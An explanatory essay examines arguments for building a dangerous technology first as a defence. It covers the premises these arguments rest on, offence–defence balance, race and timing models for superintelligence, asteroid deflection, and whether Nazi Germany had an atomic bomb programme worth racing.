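# Building one dangerous technology first to defend against another

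## What is the argument for building a dangerous technology first?

In early 1939, the German scientists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann announced the discovery of nuclear fission. The news raised fears of a German atomic bomb, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) recounts. The physicist Leo Szilard consulted his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, and Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt in August. The physicists reasoned that if such a bomb was possible, the United States should not be without one.

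Their reasoning is the best-known case of a build-first argument, the claim that people should build a dangerous technology soon because having it protects against a greater danger. Others have made similar arguments for hydrogen bombs, germ weapons, experiments on dangerous viruses and molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build objects atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves). The argument is current again in artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a widespread American belief that the country is already racing China. Unlike ordinary enthusiasts for a technology, people who make a build-first argument grant that it is dangerous, and they say the danger is a reason to hurry.

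### Three forms

The simplest form of the argument is that a rival may soon have a weapon, so one's own side should get the same weapon, preferably first.

Another argument is for building one technology as a defence against another. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms the best humans in almost every field) should come early, partly because it would shorten the period in which the world had dangerous nanomachines and no defence against them. This argument depends on which technology arrives first and whether it would reduce the danger from the second, and it applies even when there is no rival to beat.

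In the life sciences, people usually make this argument to justify an experiment. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Its supporters hope that what they learn will protect people by showing which natural strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. The danger is that the pathogen escapes or that somebody copies the work.

### The seven premises

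Whatever its form, a build-first argument depends on seven claims of fact.

1. The threat is real and near. A rival, a criminal group or nature will probably produce the greater danger soon.
2. The builder can win the race. Winning means having working protection before the threat arrives, which may take much longer than having a working device.
3. Possession protects. The technology, or the knowledge gained in making it, prevents the harm or limits it.
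4. Building does not hasten or spread the danger. Rivals do not speed up in response, and designs, materials and skills do not leak to people who would otherwise have lacked them.
5. The new technology's own danger is smaller than the danger it removes. Accidents and misuse by the owner count here, as well as theft.
6. No safer means would do. Treaties, bans, better intelligence, harmless defences and plain delay would all leave more danger behind.
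7. The effort stops if its reason disappears. Somebody keeps checking whether the threat still exists and has the authority to end the work.

Proof that an enemy has a weapons programme establishes only the first of these claims. Some of the claims also weaken others, because a nearer threat is harder to overtake and a more distant one leaves more time for something safer.

Much of the urgency comes from a judgement about how bad it would be to come second. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) argued that a state that can survive being cheated need not act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. His example was the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe.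 The two sides could have agreed on every fact about the Soviet programme and still disagreed about how dangerous a Soviet lead would be.

### What counts as protection

The word "protects" in the third premise covers both defence and deterrence. Defence stops an attack or limits its damage, as vaccines and interceptors do. Deterrence prevents an attack by threatening retaliation. An atomic bomb can deter an atomic attack in this way, though it cannot intercept a bomb that has been launched. Deterrence works only against an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose, so it is no use against a laboratory leak or a machine that copies itself.

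How feasible defence is depends on the offence–defence balance, which is the cost of attacking with a technology compared with the cost of protecting against it. Jervis asked whether a state has to spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar that the other side spends on forces that could attack. He separately considered whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the blow. The cost comparison mainly affects arms races, while an advantage in striking first makes a crisis more likely to end in war.

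Later writers turned the dollar test into a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out a hidden assumption: a fixed ratio implies that $6 million would just suffice against $2 million, and so on at every scale. They start instead from a function F(A, D), the success that an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. For a chosen level of success S*, one of their two measures of the balance is

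R(D) = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

The balance between attack and defence may change as investment grows. Extending a wall from half a border to all of it doubles the cost but far more than doubles the protection, because invaders can no longer go round it. "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" models ground invasions and cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, and finds that in both, rising investment favours attackers at low levels and defenders at high ones. An early, thinly spread version of a protective technology might therefore help attackers, even if a mature version would not.

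The balance between offence and defence also depends on who the opponents are. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on AI and biotechnology, gives the example of an imaginary country that fortifies its borders against invasion. One of its neighbours has a stock of contagious germs but has never dared to release them, for fear that the infection would spread back across the border. The new walls remove that fear, so although they are defensive, they make the worst attack on the country easier.

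### How protection can add to the danger

Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Jervis observes that such a fleet was bound to threaten any state with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate, whatever the British intended. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which a state's steps to protect itself look threatening to others, who respond and leave both sides less safe. Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. A secret crash programme for a weapon of mass destruction makes the dilemma worse on both counts, because the weapon favours attack and it is hard for other states to tell whether it is meant for defence.

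Jervis adds that where attack has the advantage, states cannot safely wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming, and peaceful states arm against each other because each mistakenly believes the other is hostile. This is a problem for both the first and fourth premises. A rival who had no programme may start one after learning of the effort to beat it, which then makes the original fear look justified.

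Protective work can also add to the danger directly, through dual use. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) explains that in arms control, the term commonly means that a technology has both civilian and military uses. Biologists have a related category, dual-use research of concern. A horizon scan for the World Health Organization (WHO) defines it as life science research that is intended to be beneficial but that someone might misapply to do harm, and lists the synthesis of poliovirus as an example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), software tools that detect vulnerabilities for defenders may also help intruders find and exploit them. The problem is most serious for the laboratory form of the argument, because findings about what makes a virus more contagious are also useful to anyone trying to make one.

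### Differential technological development

If some inventions protect people from others, the order in which they arrive matters. In 2002, Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for an effort to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up helpful ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. He thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and that with self-replicating nanomachines a single breach could be terminal. But people can influence the speed of development and perhaps the sequence. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay the agents of germ warfare for as long as possible.

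Protective technologies such as diagnostics can be justified without a build-first argument, which is needed only when the protective technology is itself hazardous. Bostrom's paper is permissive about such cases. He wrote that developments that advance attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless they come from countries "we identify as responsible", in which case they help by lengthening the lead over potential enemies. But most governments consider themselves responsible, so each side can apply this rule in its own favour, and it does nothing to relieve the security dilemma.

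Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, restated the principle as changing the relative timing of technologies to make use of the ways they reduce each other's risks. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, draws on that work and describes helpful technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend against it, or substitute for it so that it becomes unnecessary. These are the options to consider under the sixth premise before concluding that only the dangerous one will do.

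Another option is to ban the technology. Sandberg reviewed attempts to restrict everything from margarine to blinding laser weapons and found that none was completely effective. Bans worked better where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people wanted it and where a single authority made the decisions. People who argue that someone will build the technology anyway can cite what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture, the idea that continued research will eventually yield every important capability. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when, so a ban could still allow time to develop a defense. For example, a ten-year delay would be useful if a vaccine took eight years to develop.

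The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, also thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, which can be useful just as an ordinary door lock is useful against burglars. He worries more that the definition often fails to sort dangerous technologies from protective ones. A nuclear force that can retaliate is meant to deter attack, but it can also devastate a country. A missile shield looks defensive, but a state that has one has less to fear from retaliation and may be more willing to strike first. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or give companies and governments some control over people's minds. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, whereas Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate alone. Nielsen considers vaccines protective on balance,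 though a state can withhold them from a group or develop them as part of a plan for germ warfare. He objects that superintelligence would increase the danger from nanomachines if it helped attackers more than defenders, but he finds it at least plausible that protection will come to depend on superintelligence.

Nielsen reports that well-informed people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, but disagree about which answer is obvious. He leaves open whether the category is useful for long-range decisions, and recommends that independent judges re-examine each case regularly. That seems right, because most of his examples depend on who holds the technology and how others react, and we can't learn either from a description of the device.

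### Judging in advance and in hindsight

A fair judgment of a decision to build depends on what the people who made it believed, what was true, what they could have known from the evidence they had or could have obtained at the time, and what would probably have happened if they had chosen differently.

A decision to build a dangerous technology first can be reasonable even if it rests on a false premise, as long as the evidence available at the time made that premise likely enough, given the stakes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* quotes Einstein as saying later that he would never have lifted a finger had he known that the Germans would not succeed. He could not have known that in 1939. Buying fire insurance is likewise reasonable even if the house never burns. But a weapons programme, unlike insurance, may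 start an arms race, so the people deciding should consider in advance the harm of acting on a false alarm.

How much someone could have known about whether a race was real depends on their position. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, quotes Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND research institute in the late 1950s. Highly classified official information had given Ellsberg what seemed "good reason to believe" in a desperate race with the Soviet Union, but he later called the fear an illusion. An analyst who received those estimates had less means of checking them than the agencies that produced them, so a false belief that is excusable in the analyst can be careless in the agencies. Belfield's first lesson is to make sure that the race exists, because that information is so valuable.

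Forecasters have also underestimated a rival's progress. Belfield notes that an American estimate gave the Soviet Union a decade to build a nuclear bomb, but the first Soviet test came sooner, in 1949. Someone who looked only at false alarms would trust warnings too little.

What would otherwise have happened is the least certain question, because nobody can observe the alternative. The evidence has to be indirect, such as what the rival was spending, whether the rival's programme was a response, and how soon the technology would have appeared without a crash effort. A good outcome does not settle the question either, because if the feared attack never came, the weapon may have deterred it or the enemy may never have planned one.

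## When does building it first lower the total risk?

Most of the seven premises are matters of degree, and a small model with two technologies shows how they trade off against each other. Technology A is the protector, technology B is the threat, and somebody will sooner or later build both. Taken alone, A has a probability a of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, and B has a probability b. If A comes first, a fraction k of B's risk remains. If B comes first and the world survives it, A's developers have had longer to prepare, and a fraction m of A's risk remains. The chance of surviving both is

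A first: (1 − a)(1 − kb)

B first: (1 − b)(1 − ma)

With some rearranging, building A first gives the better chance if

(1 − k) × b/(1 − b) > (1 − m) × a/(1 − a)

The terms b/(1 − b) and a/(1 − a) are the odds of a catastrophe from B and from A. Building A first lowers the total risk only if the share of B's danger that A would remove, multiplied by B's odds, exceeds the share of A's danger that waiting would remove, multiplied by A's odds.

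Suppose that a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, that A removes four-fifths of the risk from B (k = 0.2), and that waiting does nothing to make A safer (m = 1). Building A first gives a survival chance of 0.8 × 0.94, or 0.752. Letting B come first gives 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. When m is 1, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so A should come first however dangerous it is, as long as it gives some protection. The world must face the same risk from A in either order, but building A first means its protection is in place when B arrives.

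If a crash programme doubles A's risk to 0.4, while patient work would have kept it at 0.2, rushing gives a 0.564 chance of avoiding both disasters and waiting gives 0.56, so the gain almost vanishes. If the builders also overrated the threat, and b is really 0.02, the chance is 0.598 with rushing and 0.784 with waiting.

| Case | Rush A | B first, then a careful A | Never build A |
|---|---|---|---|
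| Haste costs nothing, b = 0.3 | 0.752 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Haste doubles a, b = 0.3 | 0.564 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Haste doubles a, b = 0.02 | 0.598 | 0.784 | 0.98 |

The last column drops the assumption that somebody will build A regardless. If people can refrain from building it, they face only B's risk, which is better than a rushed A in both cases where haste adds risk. A build-first argument therefore depends in large part on the belief that A is inevitable.

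With the hurried figures, rushing against an overrated threat is also a much worse mistake than failing to rush against a real one. It lowers the chance of survival by 0.186, compared with 0.004. Someone who thought b was either 0.3 or 0.02 would need to be about 98% sure it was 0.3 before rushing made sense.

The probability b corresponds to the first premise, that the threat is real and near. The fraction k measures how well possession protects, which is the third premise, and a measures the technology's own danger, which is the fifth. The sixth premise, that no safer means would do, depends on m, because delay is one of the safer means. It also depends on how A compares with never building the technology or with building a harmless protector instead. The seventh is about whether anyone stops the programme when the estimate of b falls from 0.3 to 0.02 halfway through.

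That leaves the second and fourth premises. If a builder rushes and still loses the race, the threat arrives with no protection in place, and a hastily built A follows it. With the figures above, survival in that case is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, so a 3% chance of losing is enough to cancel the small advantage of rushing. If rivals speed up in response to work on A, b rises or B arrives sooner. If A's designs leak and help people build B, k rises. Once k exceeds 1, A increases the danger it was meant to reduce, and no value of m between 0 and 1 can justify building it first.

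### Step risk and state risk

In the model, each technology is dangerous once, when it arrives, but many dangers persist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished step risks, which people run once when they make a transition such as creating a new technology, from state risks, which add up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk, because without any means of deflection, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. This accumulation is a reason to end a state risk soon. A step risk doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes, so the choice between speed and delay depends on whether preparation makes the step safer.

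Suppose that A would end a state risk of h per year, and that A's own step risk shrinks as people prepare. Another year of waiting costs a probability h of catastrophe. It is worth that cost as long as it raises the chance of a safe arrival, 1 − a, by a larger proportion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a 2021 model by Binder with the same rule. If the step risk shrinks by 10% a year, the best moment to build comes when

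a = h/(0.1 + h)

With a state risk of 1% a year, that means building once the step risk has fallen to about 9%. With a state risk of 0.1% a year, it means waiting until the step risk is about 1%. If the step risk starts at 40%, the wait is roughly 15 years in the first case and 37 years in the second. It therefore makes sense to build sooner when the state risk is high and to prepare longer when the step risk is high, as long as the preparation is reducing the step risk. If safety research has stalled, waiting only prolongs exposure to the state risk.

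### What racing does to the step risk

So far we have assumed that haste raises A's risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives this effect from the incentives of competing teams. The paper is about artificial intelligence, but its model fits any race with a large prize for finishing first.

There are n teams, and each has a level of skill drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team also chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the technology. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of precaution, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium,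 a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, the probability of disaster is

1 − μ/(en) when en is greater than μ, and otherwise zero.

When μ = 2, the range of skill is twice the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With full enmity, two teams take complete precautions and the risk is zero, while five teams produce a risk of 60%. Halving the enmity among the five lowers the risk to 20%.

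Giving the teams more information can raise the risk. With the same two hostile teams, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team knows its own skill, and to about 42% if each also knows the other's. A leader who sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut precautions than one who sees nobody near. Belfield's advice to find out whether a race exists is compatible with this result, because all the teams in the model already know that they are racing. Learning how close a rival is can make a team less careful, whereas learning that there is no rival would take it out of the race.

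These results are a problem for anyone who joins a race so that a responsible builder will win. An extra team always increases the danger when skills are either unknown or known to everyone, though it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own skill, if skill matters enough. The new entrant will probably reply that it takes better precautions than its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same motives, so their model can't settle whether that is true. It does show that a team can abandon precautions because of its position in the race, even if it fears a disaster as much as anyone.

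### How much state risk is there?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives rough estimates of how delaying superintelligence would change existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and that each year of work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Delay would also prolong exposure to state risks, which accumulate over time. For these, McAleese used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk per century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. McAleese's total for state risks was 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the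 estimated yearly gain from alignment work. If state risks were the only other danger, delaying superintelligence by a thousand years would add little risk.

Other new technologies strengthen the case for speed. Ord's estimates of the risk this century from engineered pandemics and other inventions, some of them unforeseen, add up to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first and worked as intended, it might get the world safely past all of them. McAleese calls this the reordering strategy, and Bostrom makes the same case for developing superintelligence before nanomachines. But hurrying leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit. McAleese preferred to slow down the other dangerous technologies as well, which would improve the order without reducing the time to prepare.

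Spread evenly over a hundred years, an 8% risk is about 0.08 percentage points a year, far below the one point that McAleese credited to a year of research. Reordering therefore lowers the total risk only if a particular danger is about to arrive, or if a year of research achieves less than about a twelfth of what McAleese assumed. McAleese guessed the one-point figure by assuming steady progress over 50 years. If it is ten times too high, the comparison with state risks still holds, but the comparison with other new technologies becomes nearly even.

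People often cannot choose which technology to speed up, because the same research leads to several. John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that military secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) quotes him and replies that a few years' separation could be quite valuable if powerful AI is near. Its main question is whether to speed up science as a whole when science may soon enable people to design deadly viruses. One of its opening examples concerns the order in which technologies arrive. A philanthropist's grants speed up science and so bring forward the tools for bioterrorism, but not the defence against them, which comes from AI companies that the grants do not affect.

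Clancy weighs past gains in income and health against the higher death rate in a coming "time of perils". If civilisation is not at stake, faster science remains worthwhile unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year, or about 12 million in a population of eight billion. The forecasts Clancy trusts most, from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-run risks, are well below that. Half the participants were specialists and half were generalists with good forecasting records.

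The answer becomes uncertain once extinction is included. The specialists' estimates of the annual risk of extinction were about 140 times the generalists'. In one version of the model, the specialists' figures imply that science should not be sped up if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans towards the generalists, and also considers "racing to safety", where faster progress shortens the dangerous period by bringing the defences sooner. In a 2020 model by Aschenbrenner, which Clancy discusses, this can happen because a richer society spends more on safety. Growth raises the danger in each year but may reduce the number of dangerous years. We can't tell from Clancy's figures which case is right, because the largest disagreement is over the size of a risk that nobody has observed.

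### Whose survival counts

In his 2014 book, Bostrom treated the state risks of a world without superintelligence as low compared with the step risk of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the book, this was a big reason for his doubts about fast progress in computer hardware. Yet in the 2026 working paper, he finds that people should often accept very high risks from superintelligence and launch it soon. Much of the difference comes from whose interests he counts in each work.

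The paper takes a person-affecting view, which considers only people who are alive now. For them, ordinary death is a state risk. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will eventually kill. In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving an expected 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy rises as long as

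(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the promised medicine. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

Under the rule for state and step risks, people who agree on every fact about the technology could still choose very different launch dates, depending on whose interests they count. An average of 40 remaining years of life implies a yearly death rate of about 2.5%, more than 800 times McAleese's figure for existential state risk. If the danger of superintelligence shrinks by 10% a year, someone who counts only the lives of present people should launch when the risk falls to about 20%. Someone who counts only the survival of humanity, and uses McAleese's figure, should wait until it falls to about 0.03%. Starting from a risk of 40%, the first person would wait about seven years and the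 second about seventy.

Some of the complications in later versions of Bostrom's model favour waiting. People may value the next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, or be unwilling to risk the life they have for a much longer one. Both usually lengthen the best delay, though valuing the near future more shortens it if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast, and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. For most of the values Bostrom tried, the best delay was a few years at most.

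Perhaps the most useful refinement is to separate building a system from deploying it. Until the system exists, safety researchers must work on weaker substitutes. Once they can test the system itself, Bostrom expects rapid progress that then slows. In many cases the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. This gives a reason to build a dangerous technology early even if nobody intends to use it immediately. But it works only if the builder can pause, and in the race that Armstrong and colleagues described, a builder with a close rival risks losing by pausing. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause might push the work towards less scrupulous developers, or come so early that people lose patience before a pause would be useful.

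Bostrom says that none of this is a policy recommendation. An opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside for length. The 97% figure is therefore based only on the life expectancy of people alive today. It leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, so anyone who cares about those people can't use it to decide what risk of extinction is acceptable.

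### Deflecting asteroids

Asteroid strikes are a state risk that people have measured fairly well, and the means of preventing them is also dangerous. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at one in a few thousand. The most widely discussed defence was to nudge the asteroid off course with a series of nuclear explosions near it. Anyone who could do that could also nudge a harmless asteroid towards the Earth, although Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude.

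Even a defence that looks harmless, such as a survey of asteroids, would help an attacker. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids that crossed the Earth's orbit and were as large as a kilometre across. One suitable for use as a weapon would come along only about once a century among so few. A survey that found nearly all of the estimated 2,000 might let someone choose one, divert it and cause an impact within a few years. One known asteroid, 1991 OA, would pass close enough in 2070 for explosions totalling about 60 megatons to send it into the Earth.

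Sagan and Ostro concluded that the danger of misuse was "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. They gave no estimate for misuse and only observed that madmen have governed modern states. They put the odds of a natural impact at about 1 in 5,000 per century, or 1 in 500,000 per year. Even a perfect defence would therefore increase the total danger if the yearly chance of somebody using it to cause an equally bad impact was above 1 in 500,000.

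Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that Sagan exaggerated this threat. An asteroid is a poor weapon because an attacker can use it only once, cannot easily hide it and must wait months or longer for it to arrive. Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is also much harder than deflecting one, since a defender only needs it to miss, and a defender could push it away again. Researchers at RAND thought that asteroid weapons might be "of only academic interest" to states with nuclear arsenals. A group that wanted to kill indiscriminately would find germs far cheaper. The essay concedes that armed forces sometimes pursue weapons with little military use, and that the danger may grow if people settle other planets. These are still good reasons to think misuse unlikely, but it is hard to say whether it is less likely than 1 in 500,000 a year. A defender can also push an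 asteroid back only after noticing that it has moved. Existing surveys look for new objects and do not recheck the roughly 30,000 in the catalogue, according to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?*

Sagan and Ostro's second argument does not depend on a high rate of misuse. They supported the survey, at an estimated cost of $300 million, and wanted to put off developing deflection until it found an object on a collision course. A large asteroid would probably give decades of warning or more, so waiting would sacrifice almost no safety, and later methods would be cheaper and less dangerous. An enemy's weapons programme does not give that much warning. *The Deflector Selector* (2018) states the objection to waiting, that a defence is useless if it takes longer to develop than the warning allows.

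The strength of that objection depends on the asteroid's size. Byers and Boley (2023) report in *Planetary Defence* that astronomers have probably found well over 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, which strike about once every 500,000 years. The survey has removed much of the uncertainty about the largest asteroids without anyone building a way to move them. But astronomers had found only about 30% of the objects between 140 metres and a kilometre across, and one of those could devastate a region. In July 2019 they spotted an asteroid between 57 and 130 metres across one day before it passed within 65,000 kilometres of the Earth. Comets from the outer solar system can be large and still give only a few months' warning, though Sagan and Ostro thought that a defence against them was beyond the world's means. Waiting for a warning is therefore a good policy for large asteroids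 but a poor one for smaller asteroids that nobody has catalogued.

Later writers have worried more about accidents than about malice. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) describes a "Real Deflection Dilemma", in which any attempt at deflection endangers people who were previously safe, because if the push is too weak, the asteroid may hit a different country. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) considers the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to the Earth in 2029. Its path lies near several "keyholes", small regions of space that would put it on course for a later impact if it passed through one. A research spacecraft that accidentally hit Apophis might push it into a keyhole.

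NASA limited this danger when it first tested deflection, in September 2022. Its 600-kilogram DART spacecraft carried no explosives and struck Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 32 minutes. By choosing one of a pair, NASA could measure the push's effect on that orbit without risking a change in the pair's path around the Sun.

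## Was there a German atomic bomb to beat?

The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1939 had to judge the threat from scraps of information and from what they knew of their former colleagues. They had no equivalent of the surveys astronomers can use to look for a dangerous asteroid before anyone builds the means to move it.

### What the fear rested on

Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany still had some of the world's best nuclear physicists. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), Einstein told Roosevelt about two signs of German interest: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments. Einstein thought a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future, but he called a bomb "much less certain" and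 thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked only for a permanent, perhaps unofficial, contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and some money for university experiments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Roosevelt responded by creating a Uranium Committee and providing $6,000.

The argument for building a bomb to deter one came from Britain. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. No shelters could protect large numbers of people from such a bomb, so they thought the most effective reply was "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". Because separating the uranium would take at least several months, it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have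 the weapon. They argued that Britain should begin at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb to attack.

Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of the same idea. They also thought it would be difficult to find out, because a separation plant need not be large enough to attract attention. That assumption was badly wrong, and it made a German bomb almost impossible to rule out. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that one of the American separation plants was among the largest buildings in the world. By the end of the war, the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was using almost 1% of the country's electricity. Frisch and Peierls had also greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needed. Accurate figures would have given them less reason to fear a hidden German plant or to think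 that Britain could build a plant of its own.

Their memorandum led to a British inquiry. The MAUD Committee (1941) concluded that a bomb was practicable, that a plant would cost about £5 million and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Its main evidence about Germany was that the Germans had taken great trouble to obtain heavy water, which is useful in some kinds of reactor. This was weak evidence of a bomb, because the committee had decided that heavy water had little immediate military value. But its members suspected that the Germans might have realised this too, and thought that the British method would probably occur to "any capable physicist". On that reasoning, the committee could not have been reassured whether the Germans kept seeking heavy water or lost interest in it.

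The committee also gave a reason for building the bomb that did not depend on Germany. It argued that even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, the effort would not be wasted unless there was complete disarmament, because no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon. Even before the main effort began, this undercut the seventh premise, that the effort stops if its reason disappears.

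The report impressed the Americans. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it encouraged those who wanted a larger programme and was a reminder that Germany had set aside much of a leading Berlin institute for uranium research in 1940. Many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942.

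### What Germany was doing

German scientists worked on uranium throughout the war, in a small group called the Uranium Club. Popp and colleagues give its budget as about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. Germany produced about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the entire war, while a single low-powered American reactor at Oak Ridge held 100,000 kilograms.

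The two countries' reactor experiments had reached roughly the same stage by mid-1942, although the Americans were using far more material. By then, however, the German authorities had decided against an industrial effort. In December 1941, as the invasion of the Soviet Union faltered, they ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army Ordnance Office reviewed the uranium work in February 1942 and passed it to a civilian research council. In June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile and instead backed the V-2 rocket, which eventually cost 2 billion marks, 200 times as much as the uranium research.

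Historians give several reasons for the decision. *Are you really in a race?* lists the expected delay of three or four years, the shortage of labour and materials, and Heisenberg's inability to guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The historian Mark Walker emphasises the course of the war. While Germany seemed to be winning, it had little need for a wonder weapon, and once it began to lose, the army wanted quicker results.

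Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never had a bomb programme to abandon. No German scientist wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no sound estimate of what a bomb required or what it would do. The scientists did no work on the fast-neutron reaction in uranium-235 that makes a bomb possible. They did know, though, from an American paper published in June 1940, that a reactor should produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium. The army's long report of February 1942 praised this possibility but described no work on it.

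Popp and colleagues think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb even if it had tried, because separating the uranium took most of the Manhattan Project's money and labour. They think a few plutonium bombs might just have been ready in 1944 if Germany had started a determined programme by about mid-1940 and met no major delays. Germany would have had to do in four years, probably in underground plants, what took the Allies more than five.

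So the fear was not absurd, but this scenario is a problem for the second premise, that the builder can win the race. The first American bomb was not ready until July 1945. In the one case where Popp and colleagues think German bombs were conceivable, the Allies would have gone perhaps a year without a bomb of their own to deter an attack. A late deterrent might still have been much better than none.

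The first direct evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent to follow the Allied armies through Europe. The team searched for German laboratories, equipment and scientists (Ferreiro, 2022). By November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon (Nuclear Museum, *The Race for the Bomb*). The mission went on to collect about 400 secret German reports but never found even the preliminary stages of bomb development.

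After Germany's surrender, the British held ten of the scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, describes their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first suggested the story came from "some dilettante in America". When he doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, Otto Hahn reminded him that he had once said a bomb needed very little. A week later, Heisenberg produced a better but still inaccurate calculation. He also said that in the spring of 1942 the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers.

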